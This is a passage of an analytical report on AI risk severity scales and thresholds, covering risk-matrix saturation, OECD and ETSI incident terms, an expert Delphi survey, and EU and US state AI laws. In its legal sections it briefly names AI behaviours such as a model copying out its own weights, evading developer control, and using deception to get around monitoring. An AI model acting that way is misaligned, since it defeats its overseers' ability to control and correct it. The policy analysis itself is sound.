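The mean is 10⁶ × ln 8,200, or about 9 million deaths. An analyst who entered every event at the lower limit of the class would use 1 million, about a ninth of that. Past events wouldn't reliably correct the error, because a record of 100 events would have only about an 8% chance of including one with more than a billion deaths.

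The table excludes a small probability. At 8.2 billion deaths, 10⁶/N is still 1 in 8,200, and the calculation above drops that probability and rescales the rest. Assigning it instead to an event that kills everyone raises the mean to about 10 million, a tenth of which comes from that event.

How much each range of death tolls adds to expected deaths depends on how steeply the tail falls. If the chance of at least N deaths falls as 1/Nᵃ, each tenfold band contributes 10¹⁻ᵃ times as much as the band below it, which is a tenth as much when a = 2 and about three times as much when a = ½.

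| Chance of at least N deaths falls as | Mean deaths per event | Events above 1 billion deaths | Their share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 91 million | 2.1% | 66% |
| 1/N | 9 million | 0.09% | 23% |
| 1/N² | 2 million | 0.0001% | 0.09% |

With the steepest of these tails, an open top class conceals little, because the mean is only twice the lower limit. With the flattest, the mean is 91 times the lower limit. The tails have the same powers of N as the British and Dutch F–N lines, but those lines limit how often accidents may happen, while the tails describe how often they do.

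When the tail is heavy, planners who leave out extreme cases also underestimate expected deaths. The UK government bases its ratings on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. That makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but under the 1/N assumption, excluding the largest 1% of events would remove about half of the expected deaths.

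### Cox's results on risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table of likelihood classes against severity classes, with a priority such as low, medium or high in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that matrices can give identical ratings to quantitatively very different risks, which Cox calls range compression.

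Range compression happens in every class, but the limits of a closed class show how large the differences within it could be. Saturation is range compression in a top class with no upper limit, where the differences have no such bound. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that the highest risks clump together in the top class even when they are orders of magnitude apart. He also sets out Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix, one of which is that hazards at the same risk level should have roughly the same actual risk. A matrix that puts A and B in the same class and gives them the same risk level fails that condition.

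Cox also found that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. In an example that Krisper retells, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the matrix in MIL-STD-882C, an earlier version of the US military standard, both leaks would arguably be "frequent". The first leak has negligible severity, so its risk is medium, while the second has marginal or critical severity, so its risk is high. But the first leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Here the frequency scale saturates, because it puts 840 spills a week in the same class as one.

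His most striking result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this correlation in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, partly because organizations already work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

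They explain Cox's proof with a matrix of only four cells. A hazard is low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Frequency equals a constant, z, minus severity. To put numbers on this, let both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and let z be 0.75:

- A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are low, so the matrix rating is low, and the actual risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.
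- A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. One is high, so the matrix rating is medium, and the actual risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

On this line, every medium hazard has an actual risk below 0.125 and every low hazard has an actual risk above 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger risk from a medium and a low hazard would therefore always be wrong, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

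Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the idea on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, but it showed clear range compression, with a thousandfold spread of risks in the low class. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four artificial hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these were rated medium although their risk was lower than that of a real virus rated low.

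So the reversal can happen with realistic numbers, but it didn't happen with the real infections in this test. None of the 12 infections had a high or very high risk, so the test provides no evidence about the top of the matrix. The test's severity scale, adapted from Britain's National Health Service, also had a top class with no upper limit, which covered both an incident leading to death and one affecting a large number of patients.

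Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel made similar criticisms of the oil and gas industry's risk matrices in 2013. They reviewed 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated such matrices, according to JPT's summary of their work, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014). To illustrate the open top class, they used a matrix whose "catastrophic" losses start at $20 million. A loss of that size gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout.

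They also varied the limits of the classes and found that a small change could reorder the risks considerably. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. That doesn't prove matrices make decisions worse, since the fair comparison is with what the same people would decide without a matrix.

### Logarithmic classes

A scale with equal steps does not suit harms that range from one death to millions. If each class covered 100,000 deaths, all ordinary accidents would be in the lowest one. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) argues for logarithmic axes, on which each class covers a fixed multiple of the one below, and finds that they distinguish better between hazards whose risks vary widely.

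Logarithmic classes also give a reason to add ratings together. Krisper objects that adding ordinal classes has no mathematical basis, because their steps have no fixed size. If every step is a factor of ten, however, the class number is approximately a logarithm, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities:

log(risk) = log(likelihood) + log(impact)

Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020) give the example of a 10% chance of losing $100,000. The base-10 logarithms of the probability and the loss are −1 and 5, which add up to 4, and 10⁴ is the expected loss of $10,000.

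The same method ranks A and B correctly when each class covers a factor of ten and is numbered by its power of ten. A has severity 0 and likelihood −3, for a total of −3. B has severity 6 and likelihood −6, for a total of 0. The difference of 3 corresponds to the factor of 1,000 between their expected tolls.

The totals are approximate because each class covers a range. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell when both axes have tenfold bands. A hazard whose total is one point higher than another's can therefore still be the smaller risk, but one that is two or more points higher is always the larger risk.

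This guarantee fails if the top class has no upper limit. The car standard's top class has none, even though Krisper describes the standard's three ratings as logarithmic. The Ministry of Defence avoids the problem in principle by requiring each axis to cover every outcome considered possible for the system. Covering deaths from one to the whole world population would take ten tenfold classes, but the ministry says three to eight bands are usual.

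The lowest likelihood class causes a similar problem if it has no lower limit. Primatech's *Uncertainty and Subjectivity in Using Risk Matrices*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, points out that the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood covers the largest part of the range of possible risk. The hazards in that cell therefore have the most uncertain risks, although they are of greatest interest in process safety. If neither class has an outer limit, almost any expected toll could fall in that cell.

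### When sorting is enough

Defenders of risk matrices reply that matrices are meant to sort hazards, not to calculate risk. The Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project as a coarse sift, to pick out the issues that need detailed analysis, but advises against using one alone for complex or high-consequence issues. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, provided that the results inform decisions and don't drive them. Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and simulation, but that requires estimates that an organization may not have when it first lists its hazards.

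The reply is good if a detailed study follows and the decision-makers see its results. The top class then only has to signal that the hazard is serious, because the study will show how large the disaster could be. If the organization keeps only the class number, its records won't show the difference between A and B when someone has to choose between them.

Even without a further study, saturation is harmless if every hazard in the top class gets the same treatment and that treatment is sufficient for the largest of them. Airliners come close to meeting this condition because the same very strict limit applies to every catastrophic failure and the number of seats is limited. But a treatment that is sufficient for a hazard that kills one person may not be sufficient for one that kills a million. For example, a safety measure that makes any accident 1,000 times less likely would cut B's expected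 toll from 1 death a year to 0.001, the same as A's before treatment. So if A was dangerous enough to need the measure, B needs further treatment even after receiving it.

A shared top class does more direct harm when it guides a budget. An organization might have ten hazards like A, one like B, and enough money to eliminate ten of the eleven. If it ranks them by likelihood, it spends everything on the ten smaller hazards, and the expected toll falls from 1.01 deaths a year to 1, a reduction of about 1%. If it eliminated B and nine of the others, the toll would fall by 99.9%. Cox concluded that risk-matrix categories can't support an effective allocation of resources. The UK's pandemic and water-failure risks can share a cell without much harm while each has its own planners and funds, but the cell doesn't help a minister divide one budget between them.

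Deployment decisions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a regulator allows any top-class hazard with a chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. A system with hazard A would fail and one with hazard B would pass, even though B's expected toll is one death a year. To bring B down to A's expected toll, the regulator would have to set the limit at 1 in a billion, and every system that might kill one person would then have to meet that limit too.

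## How do AI severity scales grade outcomes from one death to extinction?

Unlike the car scale, most published severity scales for AI have at least one class above a single death. Their top classes have no upper limit and start at very different points. The highest term drafted for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) can apply to the disruption of one town. A survey of AI experts used a scale whose top class starts at 1 million deaths, and the top class of a third scale seems to start at about 500 million. On all three scales, extinction is in the same class as events that most of humanity would survive.

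### The OECD's terms

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the draft definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. According to the OECD's summary, *Name it to tame it*, the experts and government delegates deliberated for over 18 months.

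| Term | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | Harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
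| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

An incident counts as "serious" if it causes even one death or seriously breaches the laws that protect intellectual property, so the same term can describe a fatal accident and a copyright case.

Perset and Aranda distinguish a disaster from a serious incident by whether the community can cope, not by a fixed number of deaths. They took this test from the definitions of disaster used by the United Nations and the Red Cross. An accident that kills 40 people might overwhelm a remote village and count as a disaster there, but it could remain a serious incident in a large city with several hospitals.

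The test is useful to emergency planners, who need to know whether a place will require outside help. It also works for harms that are hard to measure in deaths, such as a long power failure. But it can miss deaths that are spread out. Suppose a faulty medical AI system contributes to 10,000 deaths over a year, across thousands of hospitals in 50 countries. Perset and Aranda allow a series of events to count as one incident, so this could be a single serious incident with 10,000 victims. It might never count as a disaster, because no single community would have trouble coping.

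The disaster class has no upper limit. Perset and Aranda write that a disaster's effect can be immediate and localized, or widespread and long-lasting, so the class covers both a valley cut off for a week and the collapse of a country. Extinction would also qualify, since it would exceed every society's capacity to cope.

The OECD's terms divide actual harm into three classes but potential harm into only two, because a serious hazard is anything that could lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda also count near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards. An AI agent that almost caused one death and an AI agent that almost disabled a country's power grid would therefore both be serious hazards. The lack of a separate class for potential disasters is a significant gap for the largest harms, because nobody could report an extinction afterward, and any recorded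 warning of one would have to be a hazard.

Perset and Aranda describe the seriousness of an incident as dependent on context, expect each jurisdiction to define it differently, and deliberately leave its assessment for further discussion. An annex lists 11 dimensions of harm, including level of severity, geographic scale (from a single entity to the whole world) and reversibility. Recording geographic scale and reversibility alongside an incident's class would distinguish harm confined to a valley from harm across a country, but the draft definitions don't require either.

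### From definitions to reporting forms

The OECD turned the terms into a reporting form the following year. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, chosen from 88 that OECD staff found in four existing databases and frameworks. Seven are mandatory, including severity, for which the person reporting chooses from hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". The number of deaths belongs to a separate, optional criterion, the quantification of harm. Someone could therefore file a complete report of a "disaster" without stating whether ten people died or ten million.

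ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, published a version for computers in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (ETSI, 2026) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI disaster almost word for word. Part 2 (ETSI, 2026) specifies the record that reporting systems would exchange. Severity is a required field, but "disaster" is not among its permitted values, which are "serious hazard", "hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "incident" again.

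The second "incident" in the schema's severity list looks like a drafting error for "disaster", which does appear in the OECD list reprinted in an annex to the same document. The schema is also missing several commas, so software would reject it as printed. But it is in a normative annex, so compliant systems have to follow it. The main text of ETSI's specification allows a free-form severity value, while the schema has only the fixed list.

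If a developer fixed the commas but didn't change the list, the highest severity value in the record would be "serious incident", which would cover every outcome from one death up, as S3 does in the car standard. The optional field for the consequences of harm wouldn't help much, because its fixed values include "death" but no number. One death and a million deaths could produce identical entries in both fields, and only the free-text description would show the difference.

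### Ten ratings for each incident

A different approach is to rate each kind of harm separately. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a framework in 2023 that separates tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, such as loss of privacy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) builds a severity scale on CSET's categories and applies it to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm and near-harm from AI systems.

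The scale covers ten kinds of harm. Five are fairly easy to count or price: injuries and deaths, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five depend more on judgment: toxic content, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm to privacy, civil rights or democracy.

Mylius had a language model, Claude Sonnet, do the rating in two steps. The model first summarized the reports on an incident and identified the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm using only the structured summary. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original news reports had led to wrong ratings.

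Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings one or two points away from what a human reader would give. Disagreements were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones. The size of a one-point error depends on how wide the classes are. If one class ended at 99 casualties and the next at 1 million deaths, as in the survey described below, a one-point error could hide a difference of several orders of magnitude. Mylius describes the trends in the data as illustrative.

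Keeping the ten ratings separate avoids the difficult task of deciding how much damage to democracy is as bad as a given number of deaths. Mylius says the levels aren't equivalent across categories, so a top rating for financial loss doesn't mean that the loss was as bad as a top rating for physical harm. The EVITA project's analysts similarly gave attacks on cars four severity ratings, which they never merged. But ten separate ratings don't put incidents in the single order that someone setting priorities needs.

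### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to produce such an order for AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025.

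The questions covered 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination to misaligned systems. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five severity classes according to how likely they thought each level of harm was in the next five years. Unlike a single rating, this let an expert record both that moderate harm was likely and that much worse harm was possible, for example by putting 70 points in the middle class and 10 in the top one.

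The five classes were negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues adapted their descriptions from CSET and Mylius and wrote them for the same ten kinds of harm. The three upper classes had these anchors for deaths and money:

| Class | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
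| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A single death is in the middle class, which leaves two classes above it. The severe class runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, a factor of 10,000, so a plane crash and a war could both be severe.

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

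| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

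"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems acquiring abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The chance for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

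Average severity separates the risks much less clearly than the chance of catastrophe does. False information scores only 0.05 below dangerous capabilities, although its chance of catastrophic harm is little more than half as high. The average treats the five classes as equally spaced, so moving one percentage point from severe to catastrophic raises it by 0.01, the same as moving one point from negligible to minor, even if the first move represents millions of additional deaths. The full distribution, which Saeri and colleagues published for every risk, is more informative.

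### Why 21.5% is not a probability of extinction

An event can be classed as "catastrophic", the top class, if it kills more than 1 million people, causes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or does intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. A 21.5% chance of "catastrophic" harm from dangerous AI capabilities therefore can't be read as the chance that AI will kill most people.

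Suppose one expert sees a 20% chance of a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody, and no chance of anything worse, while another sees a 20% chance of human extinction. Both would put 20 points in the catastrophic class, and the published average would treat their answers as identical. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, for example because money was easier to quantify, or imagined different routes to the same threshold.

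The figures for different risks also can't be added up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for that chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. For example, a cyberattack by a misaligned system could plausibly count under several of the 24 headings.

They compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, at least 60 times lower than 21.5%. The threshold alone could explain a gap of that size. If the chance of at least N deaths falls as 1/N, an event that kills at least 800 million people is 800 times less likely than one that kills at least 1 million, and 21.5% becomes about 0.03%. This is a rough check, since it treats the whole 21.5% as the chance of at least 1 million deaths.

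The choice of participants could also explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The comparison differs in both thresholds and participants, so these numbers don't show how far the two groups disagree about extinction. Asking the same 272 people about 800 million deaths would have helped to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the participants.

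The open top class also affects the comparison between the scenarios. A safety measure that limited every AI catastrophe to 2 million deaths would remove the chance of extinction but leave the experts' figures for catastrophic harm unchanged. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore reflects only how much the experts think mitigations would reduce the chance of an event in the top class. It doesn't measure any reduction in harm within that class, which could be more valuable.

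### Matching deaths, money and democracy

The first version of the scale classed a loss of $10 billion as catastrophic. Six experts tested the scale by thinking aloud as they used it, and the test showed that this threshold was too low, because estimates of current annual damage from some risks, such as cybercrime, already exceeded it. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe class at $10 billion. They point out that a loss of $50 billion therefore falls in neither class.

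The change shows how much the results depend on where the top class starts. With the lower limit, some risks would have counted as catastrophic based on damage that happens every year. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they chose as a reference level, not an objective threshold.

Matching different kinds of harm is harder. At the boundary of the top class, $100 billion corresponds to 1 million deaths, or $100,000 per death. At the top of the severe class, $10 billion corresponds to the same 1 million deaths, or $10,000 per death. At the top of the substantial class, the figure is about $1 million per casualty. Anyone who combines these anchors into one severity score treats them as if they were consistent, although they were never meant as prices.

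For political harms, the mismatch may go the other way. Saeri and colleagues give "authoritarian lock-in", a lasting dictatorship that people can't remove, as a catastrophic harm to democratic norms. They admit that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than 1 million. If so, the scale puts it a hundred times too low, but the error doesn't show because the top class has no upper limit and includes both outcomes.

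This problem goes back to the scale's origins. Mylius declined to claim that his levels were equivalent across kinds of harm, and the Delphi study then asked experts for a single distribution covering all ten kinds. Saeri and colleagues defend this as unavoidable for one scale covering 24 very different risks, and they suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. That seems right, although the study would need more than one class above 1 million deaths in order to place lock-in on the scale.

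The experts also disagreed most about the top class. Their average scores were similar, but they differed sharply in how many points they gave catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Some of that disagreement may be about how likely a catastrophe is and some about what kind to expect, but the published distributions can't separate the two because the scale has a single class for everything above 1 million deaths.

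### Six levels of harm severity

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organization, has published a scale with more classes at the high end. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the method nuclear engineers use to estimate how a chain of failures could damage a reactor core. An assessor first looks for hazards in the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the actions open to it. The assessor then traces the path from each hazard to harm in society and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the system.

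Wisakanto and colleagues ask for estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because advanced AI has little or no accident record from which to calculate exact probabilities. The severity bands are called Harm Severity Levels, and there are six. Their limits appear to come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Multiplying 21 by each of the next four numbers in turn gives:

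- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

Including 21, there are five limits, which separate six levels. The table below uses these calculated limits and values each death at $10 million, which seems to be the rate used for the framework's money figures. The exact limits in the workbook are better for applying the levels.

| Level | Deaths | Width of the level | Loss at $10 million per death |
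|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 21 | – | Less than $210 million |
| 2 | 21 to 714 | Factor of 34 | $210 million to $7.1 billion |
| 3 | 714 to 39,270 | Factor of 55 | $7.1 billion to $393 billion |
| 4 | 39,270 to 3.5 million | Factor of 89 | $393 billion to $35 trillion |
| 5 | 3.5 million to 503 million | Factor of 144 | $35 trillion to $5,000 trillion |
| 6 | More than 503 million | Factor of 16, up to 8.2 billion people | More than $5,000 trillion |

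Because the levels widen, six steps cover a range that would take ten tenfold classes. But each step spans 1.5 to 2.2 orders of magnitude, so a score that treats one severity step as equal to a tenfold change in likelihood underweights severity.

At $10 million per death, level 6 would start at a loss of about $5,000 trillion. That is several times the value of everything people own, so any table with realistic money figures has to abandon this rate before level 6. The rate is still useful for checking other scales. It makes the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of that study's threshold for deaths. On this valuation, the financial threshold is by far the easiest way for an event to qualify as catastrophic.

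Level 6 still groups very different outcomes. About 7.7 billion people survive at its lower limit, and nobody survives at its upper end. The death tolls at the two ends differ by a factor of only 16, so the saturation is much milder than in a class that starts at one death. But that factor understates the difference if extinction is bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

An assessor may also lose some of the detail in the severity levels when combining them with likelihood. The framework's risk table appears to give the same score, 9, to three cells at its high end. If two of those cells were levels 5 and 6 at the same likelihood, hazards whose minimum death tolls differ by a factor of 144 would get the same score. The assessor can keep this detail by reporting the severity level next to the score.

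### The same death toll on four scales

The table below shows where six death tolls fall on the scales that assign each outcome a single class. The ETSI column uses the severity values as printed, and the last column uses the calculated limits.

| Deaths | OECD terms | ETSI record | Delphi study | Harm Severity Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious incident | Serious incident | Substantial | 1 |
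| 40 | Serious incident or disaster | Serious incident | Substantial | 2 |
| 10,000 | Serious incident or disaster | Serious incident | Severe | 3 |
| 2 million | Disaster | Serious incident | Catastrophic | 4 |
| 1 billion | Disaster | Serious incident | Catastrophic | 6 |
| Everyone | Disaster | Serious incident | Catastrophic | 6 |

An event with 2 million deaths is in the top class of the Delphi scale but two levels below the top of the Harm Severity Levels. An agency couldn't reliably convert a rating from one scale to another, because the classes overlap and the OECD's depend on where the deaths happened. The conversion would be easy if reports included an estimated death toll, which the OECD and ETSI made optional.

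The table counts only deaths, so it leaves out cases where an AI system escapes human control without killing anyone. None of the four scales has a class for such an escape. An assessor would have to grade it under another kind of harm, such as disruption of infrastructure or damage to democratic norms.

A class also has little effect until someone decides what should happen when an event reaches it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident is too large for one country to handle alone, and it proposes a common framework for deciding this. Using the OECD's disaster class as the trigger would call for international help after an accident in one village, because the class refers to a community's capacity to cope. It could also miss 10,000 deaths spread over 50 countries,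 where coordination between governments would be most useful.

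## Where do AI laws and company policies set their severity thresholds?

Lawmakers and AI companies mostly set a trigger threshold, a single level of harm at which a duty begins, instead of using a scale. The European Union (EU) counts one death as a serious incident, three US states start their definition of catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and OpenAI's safety policy starts at thousands.

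A trigger threshold is in effect a scale with two classes, because its user only has to decide whether an outcome reaches the line. The upper class has no limit, so the threshold saturates by design. If a law requires a report when more than 50 people die, it treats an accident that kills 60 the same as one that kills 60 million. This does little harm if the duty is only to notify the authorities, but it matters more if the duty is to install safeguards, because a larger disaster may call for stronger ones.

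### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one definition for incidents that have already happened and another for harm that a model could cause. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the first from Article 3(49). A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the running of critical infrastructure
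- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list closely resembles the OECD's "serious AI incident", but the Act has no equivalent of the OECD's disaster class above it.

The word "irreversible" applies only to infrastructure, where a disruption must be both serious and irreversible to meet the definition. A week-long blackout that engineers fully repair might therefore not qualify unless it also harms someone. Harm to property or the environment only has to be serious. DLA Piper reports that many of the terms are undefined or vague and that industry has criticized this. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have no measurable test for serious harm to health.

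The second definition, "systemic risk", covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under point 65, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

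This definition does not specify a number of deaths. The systemic-risk rules apply to a model because of its capabilities, and the EU AI Act presumes these are high enough once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among the possible harms. Its most concrete indication of scale is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. Human extinction and the loss of one city would both qualify as systemic risks.

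Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Gomez and colleagues list its four high-risk domains as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Companies that sign the Code define tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do rather than by how many people it could kill. The Code lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a feature that can contribute to a systemic risk, but it has no separate tier for such harm.

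The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signatories have two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, such as a model copying out its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), ten days for a death, and 15 for the remaining harms. These deadlines depend on the kind of incident and not on the number of deaths. Signatories have ten days to report a death whether one person died or a thousand, but only two to report an irreversible infrastructure failure, even if it hurts nobody.

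The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation, so developers will find the current wording and dates in the consolidated text.

### One definition in three US states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives exact numbers. The wording here comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

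- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of frontier models whose annual revenue is above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

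Fifty-one serious injuries with no deaths meet the definition, so a serious injury counts the same as a death. At the threshold, $1 billion corresponds to 50 people, or $20 million per person.

The list of conduct excludes some large accidents. If a model recommended the wrong doses to hospitals and 500 patients died, the event would probably not count, because the model didn't help with a weapon, do anything equivalent to those crimes or evade control. The single-incident condition excludes other harms because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, SB 53 has no provision for adding related incidents together. If a model committed 200 separate frauds of $10 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud might count as its own incident, far below the threshold.

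New York's law originally had a higher casualty threshold than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version that covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced this with California's definition, including the single-incident condition. It also does not count falls in share value toward the $1 billion. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

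The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definition and takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's alert, calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits begin in 2028. Whether a developer needs one depends on its revenue and the computing power it used, so the requirement is the same for a model that could harm 60 people as for one that could harm 60 million.

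None of the three laws sets a second threshold above 50 people. They allow a developer's framework to include "multiple-tiered thresholds" but don't require it. The California and New York legislatures declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is a statement of intent, and neither law provides a scale for applying it.

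### When a state requires a report

The three laws use lower thresholds for reporting incidents. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Outside tests designed to provoke it, deception by a model counts even without injury if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

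California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. These deadlines depend on urgency, not on how many people are in danger.

A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. It doesn't have to give the number of people harmed, though the description could. New York officials can choose to consider an incident's severity when deciding whether to pass a report to other agencies, so its size above the threshold can matter then.

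California has made its casualty threshold harder to revisit than other parts of its law. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the threshold. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws in annual reports, which start in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

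### Company policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written their own thresholds. The wording changes often, and SB 53 now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

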